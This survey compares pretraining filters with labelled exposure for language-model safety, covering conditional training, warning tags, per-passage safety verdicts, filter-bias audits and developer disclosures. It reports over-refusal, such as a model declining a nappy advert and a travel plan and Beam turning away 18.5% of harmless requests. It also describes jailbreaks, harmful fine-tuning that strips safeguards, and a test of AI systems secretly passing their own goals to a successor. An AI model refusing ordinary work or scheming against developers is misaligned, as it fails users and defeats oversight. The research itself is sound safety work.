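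Nobody can enforce any of these controls once a model's weights are published. Users can connect the model to any search tool and remove circuit breakers with a little training. O'Brien now considers filtering insufficient for such models and worries that his earlier work made it look better than it was. He thinks a robust defence would have to stop a model both from learning dangerous material and from reasoning about it when someone puts it in the prompt, and researchers don't yet know how to build one.

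## Can a model learn what is harmful without learning to produce it?

Labelled exposure is a third option for developers, besides safe-only pretraining and the standard pipeline. They train the model on harmful text paired with a warning tag, a judgment, a safe retelling or a refusal. The aim is a model that can recognise harmful text and respond to it well, but does not tend to produce it.

Baked-in safety, an early method for chatbots from 2020, paired abusive messages with a change of subject. Maini and colleagues took a similar approach when they added retellings and refusals to safe-only data, with good results. Other researchers leave the harmful text as it is and add a label. Their models usually learn to produce harmful text, but the developer can use the label to hold it back.

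### Marking every sentence as good or bad

Gehman and colleagues (2020) labelled whole documents as toxic or non-toxic, with little success. Korbak, Shi and colleagues got much better results in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) by labelling single sentences throughout pretraining.

They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence, and the researchers put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To generate text, they started the model off with the "good" marker. This method is called conditional training, because the model learns the probability of a sentence s given its label:

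p(s | context) = p(good | context) · p(s | context, good) + p(bad | context) · p(s | context, bad)

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model a single distribution of continuations, with decent and abusive ones mixed together. Conditional training uses labels to teach the two kinds separately, and the developer then asks for the decent kind by supplying the "good" marker. Suppose 10% of the sentences that follow an insult are toxic. An ordinary model will write a toxic sentence there about 10% of the time. A model that has learned the labels perfectly will do so only as often as toxic sentences occur among those the classifier marked "good".

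Labelling sentences also keeps civil answers to abuse in the training data, where a filter that deletes whole documents would lose them.

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with several other methods. For filtering, they dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the rest, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They also tried unlikelihood training, the most literal attempt to teach a model what is harmful without teaching it to produce it. The model is trained on the bad sentences but learns to give their words a low probability. Welleck and colleagues had introduced this method to stop models repeating themselves.

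Conditional training cut the average toxicity of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the model did about as well as an ordinary one on general language tests. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other kinds of unwanted text: personal information and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. Filtering came first or second at avoiding unwanted text on all three tasks, and it beat conditional training on Python style. But on personal information and Python it caused the largest loss of general ability, which the researchers estimated from how much a model's predictions differed from those of a much stronger model.

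They then attacked the models for ten rounds, using another language model to write prompts meant to draw out unwanted text, and then more prompts like the ones that had worked. Conditional training and filtering held up best overall. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information, and its toxicity model was very poor at predicting the last word of a passage. Every method became less robust with each round, with no sign of levelling off.

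The filtered models were more robust to attack than the ordinary models on all three tasks, which is further evidence against the strong version of the 2020 warning. However, their training data still included some harmful text, since a document with a good average score can contain an abusive sentence.

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels later in training. They trained models without labels on the first 50% or 90% of the data, then with labels on the remainder. On personal information, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for labels only in the second half and 0.0023 for labels only in the last tenth. The model with labels throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the level that a late-labelled model reached after one.

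These results support adding labels early in training rather than late, but they are weaker evidence against the standard pipeline. The late training used the same kind of web text with labels added, whereas developers normally fine-tune on curated conversations that show the model a good reply.

### Writing the label in plain words

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at Nvidia (2023) tried labels that people can read in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split a corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. In one version, they put a rounded score, such as "toxicity: 0.1", in front of a sample. In the other, they used an instruction or description instead, such as "This is a non-toxic post."

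The researchers labelled 90% of the most toxic samples and many of the least toxic ones, and left about two-thirds of the corpus unchanged. For the filtered models, they replaced each deleted sample with a harmless one. This makes those models a useful comparison, because filtering did not reduce the amount of text.

The models, which had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, then continued Gehman and colleagues' prompts. The probability that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 17% with filtering and by 61% with the written instructions. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, it fell by about 20% and 70%, respectively.

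Nearly all of that benefit depended on using the label again when generating text. The reduction was 61% when the researchers put the non-toxic instruction in front of every prompt. Without the instruction, it dropped by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than filtering achieved.

The filter was also mild, removing only 4% of samples. Stricter filters did better, but none that the researchers tried did as well as the instructions. They did not report results for toxic and harmless prompts separately, so the results can't show which method works better when the user's prompt is toxic.

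Labelled exposure also didn't clearly help the models recognise offensive text. On four recognition tests, the filtered models improved on the ordinary ones by 2.5%, and the models with written instructions improved by 1.3%. For the largest model, the gains were 11.5% with filtering and 12.7% with instructions. Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to hurt recognition, but it didn't when they replaced the missing text.

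Anyone who knows the label can also reverse it. The researchers point out that the same model writes toxic text when instructed to.

### Warning tags and a search that avoids them

Maini and colleagues' tags work without an instruction in the prompt. They inserted a special token, meaning roughly "potentially unsafe content", at random places in harmful texts, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never in safe texts. A model trained on this data learns to predict the tag when the text so far is harmful, so the tag's probability can be used to detect harmful text.

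To use the detector, they changed how the model chooses its words. Ordinary beam search writes several drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones at each step. Their version, Safe Beam Search, adds a check:

1. Extend every draft with several possible next tokens.
2. For each extended draft, compute the probability that the next token would be the warning tag.
3. Discard the half of the drafts with the highest tag probabilities.
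4. Keep the most probable of the remaining drafts and repeat.

Here is an invented example in which the model is continuing "The people next door are" and has room for two drafts.

| Next word | Probability of the draft | Probability of the tag coming next |
|---|---|---|
| vermin | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| idiots | 0.25 | 0.030 |
| new | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| away | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the two insults, but Safe Beam Search discards them and continues with the other two words. Because it only ranks drafts against each other, it still keeps half of them when every draft is harmful.

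With this search, the base model trained on all of Maini and colleagues' additions completed 11% of harmful texts, compared with 28.8% under ordinary generation. After safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time with the search and 23.0% without it.

The researchers also compared a model pretrained with the tags to one trained with them only in fine-tuning. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against the first model and about 30% against the second. The researchers conclude that a model has to learn the tag early for its effect to last.

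However, the comparison seems to involve more than the tags. The 8% figure matches the model whose pretraining data also included retellings, refusals and moral education, while the 30% model had standard pretraining. Without tags, attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time against the first kind of model and 38.8% against the second. Tags in pretraining therefore cut attack success by about three-fifths, and tags in fine-tuning cut it by a little under a quarter. Early tagging still reduced attack success more, but its advantage is smaller than the 8% and 30% figures suggest.

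### A verdict after every passage

Maini and colleagues placed their tags at random, so a tag can appear before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. Li, Tang and colleagues think this is why the tags depend on a special search. In June 2026 they proposed Safety Reflection Pretraining, which puts a judgment directly after the text it refers to. They also built MedSafetyWorld to show that models can infer harmful answers from safe facts.

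They split each document into passages of up to 100 words, ending at a sentence boundary where possible. A small classifier labelled each passage either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they inserted the label after the passage. After an "unsafe" label, they also inserted the token that ends a document. The fine-tuning data had the same format, with a label for the user's request at the start of the reply and another label after each passage of the reply. The trained model therefore writes a passage, labels it, and stops if the label is "unsafe".

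The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. To measure what pretraining contributed, they compared a model trained on the verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with one trained on them only in post-training. On a test of labelled replies, the first model identified 91.2% of unsafe replies and the second identified 80.4%. The first also raised slightly more false alarms, since 94.9% of the replies it flagged were unsafe, compared with 97.8% for the second.

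They then attacked the models, either with GCG's optimised strings or by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Where the model met the verdicts | GCG, first set of requests | GCG, second set of requests | Harmful answer already begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 21.2% | 35.7% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 22.4% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
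| Post-training only | 4.9% | 7.4% | 17.7% |
| Both | 2.9% | 1.6% | 7.5% |

Including verdicts only in pretraining did not improve the finished chatbot, which did much worse on the second set of requests than the one trained with no verdicts. The base model had improved, completing 2.9% of harmful texts instead of 9.9%, but fine-tuning on data without verdicts seems to have removed this benefit. In 2020, ordinary fine-tuning had likewise undone most of the benefit of baked-in safety.

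When the attacker began the answer, adding verdicts in post-training accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement. Including them in pretraining as well more than halved the remaining failures. The contribution of pretraining may shrink in larger models, because models that learned verdicts only in post-training improved quickly at judging text as they grew from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, though they still trailed the models pretrained on verdicts at every size.

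Frequent verdicts also helped. In a smaller model, attacks that wrote the start of the model's answer succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 39% with one every 300. But the model still judges a passage only after writing it. In one example, a user asks how to break into a car and the attacker writes the start of the answer. The model adds a line of nonsense about car parts before it declares the text unsafe and stops. A more capable model could write something useful to an attacker in 100 words, so a developer would have to hold back each passage until the model had judged it.

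### When the user controls the model

The verdicts also persisted through further fine-tuning, as long as the developer kept control. Li, Tang and colleagues considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its chatbot but runs the training itself. The company mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and starts every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. In this setup, the model complied with no harmful requests after training on mathematics, and with 7.0% of them after training on harmful examples.

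Someone who downloads the model can skip both precautions. Without them, attack success rose to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The second figure is no better than the result for ordinary safety training, which was also above 75%. Even with its special search, Maini and colleagues' released model did little better, complying with more than 60% of requests after harmful fine-tuning.

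The judgments fail here because the model also learned from the unsafe passages that came before them. Once fine-tuning removes the habit of judging, what the model learned from those passages remains.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a related method for dangerous knowledge, which marks hazardous sentences with a special token while continuing to train an existing chatbot. Fine-tuning then teaches the chatbot to refuse hazardous questions unless the token is present. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell by more than 75%, while the model kept about 90% of its competence in neighbouring subjects, a better balance than deleting whole subjects usually gives. But the method has the same weak point, because the answers are still in the model and the training deliberately makes the token unlock them.

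### When to introduce the harmful material

Parents and schools usually introduce children to cruelty and crime gradually, and Sam and colleagues tested a similar idea on language models. They trained models on safe text and added retellings, refusals and, in some runs, warning tags. These additions began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its text.

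| Test | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | The beginning |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | The beginning |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20% | The beginning |
| GCG attack | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before safety, because early safety material may teach it shallow rules. Safe Beam Search needs an accurate link between the tag and harmful text, and a model that sees the tag from the start has longer to learn that link. The GCG results don't fit that explanation, because the models that saw the tag later were more robust even with Safe Beam Search.

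Starting later also reduces the total amount of the material a model receives, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. Quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models that received the most material were not consistently the safest.

Delaying the material left models with less knowledge. Accuracy on trivia questions was 12.7% for the model that received it from the beginning, 10.0% for the one that started 20% of the way through pretraining, and about 6% for the other two. Those two had spent most or all of pretraining on text that passed the strict safety filter, which had presumably removed many of the facts.

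### Text about how AI systems behave

Labelled exposure can also come from stories and articles in which someone turns down a bad option. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to text about AI. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on it may learn to predict that AI assistants behave that way, and then do so itself when told that it is one.

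The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to filter out documents about AI, which removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and repeated other documents to replace it. For others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave either well or badly when a lot is at stake.

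To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions, and the researchers held back the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Pretraining data | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-back questions | After post-training, covered questions |
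|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, plus good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Text about AI removed, plus good behaviour | 4% | 4% | 16% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 27% |

Filtering alone helped. The filtered base model chose the bad action 14 percentage points less often than the unfiltered one, and 18 points less often on the held-back questions. If a model had to read about bad behaviour to reject it, the filtered model should have done worse. The filtered model probably wasn't just guessing, because guessing would have produced a score near 50%, and filtering moved the score further from that.

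This is evidence against the general idea behind the 2020 warning, though the test is quite different from a user typing abuse. Each question offers the model a good option and a bad one, and the model only has to pick a letter. The filter removed favourable text about AI along with the unfavourable, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reading about bad behaviour. After identical post-training, the filtered model's lead fell to about 4 points, roughly two standard errors. The researchers could afford only one training run per model, so the standard errors cover only differences in prompt wording.

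Adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and most of the advantage lasted through post-training. The added documents often describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, so they expose the model to both the harm and a reason for rejecting it. Once a model had been trained on them, filtering the rest of the corpus made little further difference. Filtering lowered the score from 9% to 4% in the base models, but after post-training the filtered model was slightly worse without a system prompt (an instruction from the developer) and slightly better with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

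The last row of the table partly supports the argument for adding 4chan posts to pretraining. Documents about badly behaved AI made the base model worse on the covered questions, yet after post-training it chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model. That happened only when the documents appeared throughout pretraining. When Tice and colleagues added them near the end, the post-trained models chose the bad action about 45% of the time. Adding raw examples of bad behaviour in the hope of making a model easier to correct would therefore be a considerable risk, because the result depends on when they are added.

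Timing mattered less for good examples. When they were added only in the last 1% of base-model training, the finished model chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they appeared throughout. The method can therefore be tried on an existing base model with little extra training. The content of the examples mattered more. Stories about kind AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, reduced bad choices much less than documents about the specific dilemmas. The added documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points.

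### What labelling costs

Labeling a corpus, like filtering it, requires running a classifier over all of the text. This takes a modest amount of computing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that scoring 1.15 trillion tokens took about 579 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips, while Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours to train one fairly small model on half as much text. Rewriting harmful documents takes more computing than labeling them, because a language model has to generate every word of the new version.

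Classification errors are a bigger problem. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* scored documents for harm from 0 to 5. When Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, checked a sample, it confirmed only about 3% of the highest scores. Of 975 documents the classifier had rated severe, 61% were harmless, including source code, spam, website ownership records, and chemical safety data sheets.

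Severe harm is rare, and that alone makes such errors likely. If a share r of documents is severely harmful, and a classifier catches a share s of those while wrongly flagging a share f of the others, then the share of flagged documents that are truly severe is

rs / (rs + f(1 − r))

Suppose 0.1% of documents are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 3% of the harmless ones. It classifies about 97% of all documents correctly, but only about 3% of the documents it flags are harmful.

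The consequences depend on what the developer does with the flag. If a filter deletes a chemical safety sheet, the model loses some useful knowledge. A warning tag leaves the knowledge in place but teaches the model that safety sheets are dangerous, so it could later refuse a question about storing bleach. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's bias against some groups' speech would carry over in the same way.

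Li, Tang and colleagues found that the classifier they used was more accurate than one of Maini and colleagues' classifiers on both requests and replies, but it still labelled more than a third of safe requests as unsafe.

Evidence on over-refusal (declining harmless requests) is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no increase when they tested their models on 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Li, Tang and colleagues tried the released version on 300 everyday requests and got helpful replies to 88.7%, compared with 93.7% for their own model with ordinary safety training and 96.0% for the one with verdicts. The released model refused to help advertise nappies, and it refused a request for a Japan travel plan in the style of Shakespeare as culturally inappropriate. The models differed in their fine-tuning data and in how much text they were trained on, so the labelled material may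 not explain the gap.

Sam and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because their models differed only in when they began receiving the added material. With ordinary generation, models that received it early were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. With Safe Beam Search, they refused a little more often, but more of the answers they gave were helpful.

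## What do developers do now, and what does filtering cost?

Developers who describe their methods mostly use the standard pipeline, with light filtering at the start. Sam and colleagues describe the usual pretraining filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful text, such as by blocking particular web addresses or explicit profanity. Post-training has to address the harmful text that remains.

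Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside their models, often omit both how much data was filtered out and how much computing power the filtering used.

### How Reflection trained Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report*, which the AI company Reflection published in November 2026, gives a fuller account than most. Beam has 501 billion parameters and open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, after removing personal data and content classed as "not safe for work", which usually means sexually explicit material. Reflection has not yet added filters for individual kinds of harm, but plans to do so for future models.

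Beam's training data therefore probably included plenty of abusive text and plenty of technical text about dangerous subjects. The model scored 61% on 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, which was narrowly the best of 13 open models and above the 31% that is enough to beat the median expert.

Reflection taught Beam to refuse harmful requests by training a separate safety model and then merging it in:

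1. Reflection fine-tuned a copy of the pretrained model on general data, of which 1.6% concerned safety. The safety examples included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests that looked harmful. Another model had written the replies with the company's safety policy in front of it, but Reflection removed the policy before training, so that the safety model would learn to reason about the principles itself.
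2. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the safety model for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. There were five harmful tasks for every harmless one.
3. Reflection trained the final model to imitate both the safety model and a second model trained for skills such as coding.

Some conversations in the first step contained harmful text in earlier turns, and Reflection trained the model only on the last reply. That way, the model could learn to recover after a conversation had gone wrong without learning to write the harmful text. This data is "curated" in the sense Llama 2's developers used, with harmful messages left in and good replies attached.

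The second and third steps pulled in opposite directions. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of refusing harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered the rate of answering harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging then lowered the first by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the step before, the overall effects were small:

harmful requests refused: 1.083 × 0.956 ≈ 1.035

harmless requests answered: 0.895 × 1.099 ≈ 0.984

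The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests in Reflection's own tests, but it also turns away 18.5% of harmless ones. Comparisons with filtering should include this over-refusal as a drawback of post-training. When Reflection increased the size of the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same training data, over-refusal fell by almost half, while performance on harmful requests got only about 3% worse.

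Reflection did not train a version of Beam with stricter filters, so these results can't show whether more filtering would have helped. But relying on post-training, as Reflection did, is riskier for an open model than for one that runs only on the developer's computers, because anyone can fine-tune an open model to stop refusing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI filtered more before pretraining its own open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes removing harmful content, especially hazardous biology knowledge, with filters OpenAI had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI then taught the models to refuse in post-training. The card's description of the data doesn't include the amount removed or a comparison with an unfiltered model. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, and suggest that success may depend on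 the details of the filter.

OpenAI has published broader statements about its more capable closed models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes more than ten trillion tokens of text, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The company says its measures for removing illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers, and matching files against known illegal material. It doesn't say how much text it removes or name the kinds of legal but harmful text it removes. It also says it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, some of which presumably contain abuse.

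OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes improvements in the model's behaviour partly to the composition of its pretraining data. This suggests that OpenAI now chooses pretraining text to influence how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In post-training, the company added protections for users under 18, including stricter limits on sexual content and romantic roleplay.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, describes cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". A classifier could sort text by quality, subject or harm, so readers can't tell from this phrase whether Anthropic filtered out harmful text. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

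Anthropic is more specific about the safeguards applied after pretraining. In a report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, it attributes Claude's protection against harmful content to human feedback, a written set of principles used in training, and classifiers that check users' prompts, none of which is a pretraining filter. Anthropic has also described training Claude not to repeat personal data that was accidentally included in its training text, even when a user asks for it. In that case, post-training serves as a backup for what the filters miss.

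Since August 2025, developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of its training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must include details about the removal of illegal content. But many insults and much hateful writing are legal, so a developer can comply without disclosing anything about how it filters them. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* says that the Commission will not audit the content itself, although it can act on complaints.

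California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its peers don't seem to take it seriously. Outsiders can't estimate from these public descriptions how much abuse was in the training data for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so neither model's behaviour is useful evidence about under-exposure.

### Whose text do filters remove?

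In 2023, Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of Llama 2's pretraining data, partly because it worried that heavy filtering might accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. It has since become easier to check whether filtering does this.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit from June 2026, tested four pretraining filters on sentences from 102,727 English web documents that mentioned people's gender or where they came from. Two of the filters were word lists: one of slurs, and the list of mostly sexual terms that C4's creators used. The other two were classifiers, one from the Dolma project that was trained on online comments, and HateBERT, which was trained partly on posts from banned Reddit communities.

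At least one filter flagged 72,659 sentences. The table shows how many of those each filter caught, depending on who the sentence mentioned.

| People mentioned | Sexual word list | Slur list | Dolma classifier | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% |
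| Central Americans | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 0.0% |

Among the pretraining filters, the over-flagging of marginalised groups comes mainly from the sexual word list, although the audit's summary describes it as a problem across systems. The slur list flagged transgender people less often than cisgender people, and the two classifiers flagged both groups at about the same rate. A developer could therefore avoid much of this bias by dropping the sexual word list.

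The percentages also cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about each group. Suppose the filters flag 200 of 1,000 sentences about one group, and the word list catches 100 of those. That group's figure in the table would be 50%. If they flag only 40 of 1,000 sentences about another group, and the word list catches 30 of those, its figure would be 75%, even though the filters remove a fifth as many of its sentences.

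The 99.3% figure for Central Americans needs particular caution because it could come from a few repetitive pages, such as adult advertising. The audit's confidence intervals for these rates don't account for such repetition, because they treat every sentence as independent.

Still, the bias is plausible because a list of sexual words can't distinguish pornography from sex education or a discussion of gender identity. Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filters had a similar bias. The audit also found that three newer safety classifiers, of the kind used on chatbot messages, flagged transgender people and women more often than cisgender people and men. A group that loses text before pretraining could therefore also have more messages blocked afterwards.

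Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure is not an error rate for the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, which sounds better than it is, because both wanted to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

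κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their kappa was 0.46, which implies they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance, so even the human judgments are a rough standard.

The most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information (76 sentences), followed by political viewpoints (54). The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one student objected that removing it would deprive people with warts of health information.

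The filters also missed harmful text. In the same documents, one of the newer classifiers labelled as toxic or demeaning 2,948 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Filtering can therefore remove harmless text about a minority group and still leave abuse of that group in the training data.

The audit covered only English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that filtering is harder across many languages, because moderation reflects cultural biases and whether a text is harmful depends on context. It still describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities.

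### Legitimate work on harmful text

Moderators, translators and counsellors work with harmful text for good reasons, and a chatbot that helps them might do so too. Meta reasoned similarly when it hoped Llama 2 could detect hate speech. Filtering might leave a model without the knowledge it needs for such tasks, but the evidence is mostly indirect. None of the experiments described so far compared filtered and unfiltered models at translating or summarising abuse, or at answering someone who describes it.

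Moderation is the best-studied task because it depends on recognising harmful text. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest that, for a developer who wants a moderation tool, fine-tuning may not always make up for what the filter removed.

Filtering may impair summarising less. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* handled unfamiliar material in the prompt well, and a harassment complaint contains most of the facts a summary needs. But its meaning can depend on coded insults that aren't explained in the complaint, and a model that had never seen those insults might leave out the worst part.

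Translation seems harder to do from the prompt alone. To translate a threat for a court, a model needs to know the equivalent expression in the other language and how severe it sounds there. If the filter has removed both expressions, the model may translate the threat too mildly.

Filtering may also affect how a model responds to a person who describes abuse. The students in the audit marked 16 sentences as worth keeping because they were first-person testimony about hate or discrimination. A filter that removes such accounts because they quote a slur also removes examples of how victims talk. General text about kindness and distress, or fine-tuning on suitable conversations, could make up for this, but the filtering experiments did not test either.

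Post-training can harm the same tasks by making a model refuse them. A chatbot that can translate a threat is no use to a court interpreter if it refuses to. To distinguish this problem from the effects of filtering, researchers would have to give filtered and unfiltered models the same post-training, then count refusals separately from bad translations.

### General quality

Filtering also reduces the amount of text available, which could make a model less capable in general. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether developers with enough computing power should filter at all. They looked for the lowest loss a model could reach on a dataset D, whatever the cost:

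L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

Here M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. Longer training meant more repetition of the same text.

Researchers took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions. One filter selected English text, while others removed repetitive pages or pages with hardly any common English words. The strictest version combined several filters with a quality classifier and kept only 2.1% of the sample. They trained many models on each version and measured their loss on three collections of cleaner text.

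The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was limited and the best when there was enough of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, showed no sign that it would ever do better on the unfiltered text than on text from the four looser filters. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. Some models also improved when the researchers added web pages with all the words in random order, perhaps because a scrambled page still shows which words tend to appear together.

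"Enough" computing power could be a very large amount for a real training run. Mohri and colleagues predict that the unfiltered version of a 240-trillion-token collection may become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By their own approximation, the cost of pretraining is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Counting only the 23.4 billion parameters that Beam uses for each token, its pretraining took about

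6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 300,000 times less than the predicted threshold, so the result is no reason for current developers to stop filtering for quality.

Reflection's experience supports the general trend. When it divided English web text into twenty quality tiers, its smallest test models did best with only the top three, while the largest did best with the top six. It kept nine tiers for Beam, an even larger model. Reflection also found that a widely used set of quality filters would have removed 80% to 88% of its selected web text on mathematics, code and science. It avoided this loss by sorting the technical pages first and designing separate filters for them.

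Mohri and colleagues filtered for language and quality, and did not test toxic output or responses to harmful requests. Their results suggest that deleting harmful pages discards some useful information, but a targeted safety filter removes much less text than their quality filters did. Filtering damaged general ability only slightly in *Deep Ignorance*, and seriously only when the filter was as strict as Welbl and colleagues' harshest.

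Quality filters can also change how much harmful text is in the training data, even when the developer doesn't intend them as a safety measure. They may remove abusive forum posts for being badly written, or remove good writing because its subject is taboo. Reflection tested classifiers on a small set of difficult pages that included well-written documents on taboo subjects. Two popular open classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while Reflection's own scored 0.91. A developer who wants to train a model on thoughtful writing about cruelty therefore has to check the quality filter as well as the safety filter.

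Running the filters takes comparatively little computing power. Casper and colleagues note that the *Deep Ignorance* filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Mistakes can waste far more, because a developer may not discover that a filter was badly designed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.
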